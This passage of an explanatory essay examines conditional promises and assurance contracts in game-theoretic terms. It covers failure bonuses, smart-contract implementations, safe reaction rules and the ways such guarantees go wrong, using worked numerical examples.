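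If the lawyer instead interprets two conditional promises to mean that neither person digs, the middle payoff falls to 2. Then the only pure equilibrium is for both to choose "never dig". An agreement should therefore state which outcome applies when more than one would satisfy it.

A small failure bonus removes the remaining bad equilibrium. Suppose a neighbour who promises to dig on condition that the other digs gets a bonus of 0.1 if the other refuses. Against "never dig", the conditional promise is now worth 2.1 instead of 2. The only pure equilibrium is then for both neighbours to make the promise, in which case nobody has to pay the bonus.

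In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025) study how people could make such promises with *smart contracts*, which are programs that run on a shared digital ledger and that nobody can change once they are running. Each player deposits money and submits a rule for how much to contribute, given what the others contribute. A central program finds a set of contributions that satisfies all the rules, makes the payments and returns the rest of the deposits.

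The theory assumes that players judge a set of rules by the outcome they like best among those that satisfy it. This rules out reading two conditional promises as satisfied when neither player contributes, so a working contract needs to make the assumption true. If nobody's rule lowers their contribution when others contribute more, the program can start with everyone at the maximum and reduce contributions until all the rules are satisfied. This finds the highest contributions that satisfy the rules, while starting from zero could find the lowest.

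Promises also avoid the ambiguity if their conditions don't form a circle. In the five-player project, if each player promises to join when at least three others do, both all-defect and all-cooperate satisfy the promises. If player 1 instead promises to join unconditionally, and each later player promises to join if the previous one does, only all-cooperate satisfies them. But player 1 could lose 5 if the others refuse to promise anything.

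It may be easier to make the condition depend on signatures. If each player promises to join when at least three others have signed the same pledge, five signatures commit everyone to joining. Nobody signing is still a weak equilibrium, as in any assurance contract without a bonus.

With more than two players, conditional rules can support so many outcomes that Gudmundsson and Hougaard concentrate on *safe* rules, which never leave a player worse off than the best result they could guarantee alone. For public goods, they favour matching the average contribution of the others, rounded down. Suppose four of five players use this rule and the fifth never contributes. If the four start at 4 each, they see an average of 3 and drop to 3, then to 2, 1 and 0. The fifth player gains nothing by free-riding, but a single refusal ends cooperation for everyone. A group that expects some refusals would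 probably do better with a threshold that can be met without full participation.

### How these promises go wrong

People with a guarantee may do less to make the project succeed. Suppose three players have joined the five-player project. Without a guarantee, each loses 1 if nobody else joins and gains 1 if a fourth does, so recruiting a fourth is worth 2 to each of them. With the guarantee, each gains 0.5 even if nobody else joins, so recruiting is worth only 0.5. Under the full network subsidy, it is worth nothing. A designer should therefore guarantee only a small gain, unless doubts about payment make a larger one necessary.

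A guarantee can also make people careless about whether the project is any good. In the bank example, insured depositors have little reason to check the bank's loans. If both depositors wait, the guarantee costs the insurer nothing when the loans bring in 240, but it costs 52 when they bring in only 150.

Some people may sign hoping the project will fail. A reader quoted in *Alex Tabarrok advocates for crowdfunding systems with refund* worries that bonuses could attract support for harmful projects. Suppose the good in the ten-person contract is worth only $60 to each person, but the price is still $80 and the project goes ahead only if all ten accept. In equilibrium, nine people accept and collect $5 each, and the tenth declines to avoid losing $20. The project fails, and its organiser pays $45 in bonuses.

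This risk may discourage people from proposing bad projects. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, argue that entrepreneurs with strong projects are more likely to offer bonuses because they are less likely to have to pay them. Investors can then treat a bonus as a sign of quality. But this works only if the organiser can't avoid paying a bonus that is due.

Paying people to sign can also attract people who don't intend to keep their promise. In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, Ogbo, Song and Han (2025) simulated firms that could agree to adopt different technologies and then break the agreement. An institution split a fixed budget between rewards for signing and rewards for complying. In one of the two games, coordination fell towards zero as more of the budget went to signing. A bonus for signing is safest when signing also commits the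 signer's money.

Finally, the parties may disagree about who has cooperated. In the five-player project, the guarantor owes 4.5 if there are three members and nothing if there are four. If a fourth player does half the work, the guarantor has a strong reason to count them as a member, and the other three have a reason to object. A smart contract can't settle this, because it can check whether a deposit was made but can't measure physical work, such as how deep a ditch is. If the work is hard to measure, the parties need to agree on who will judge it before anyone signs.
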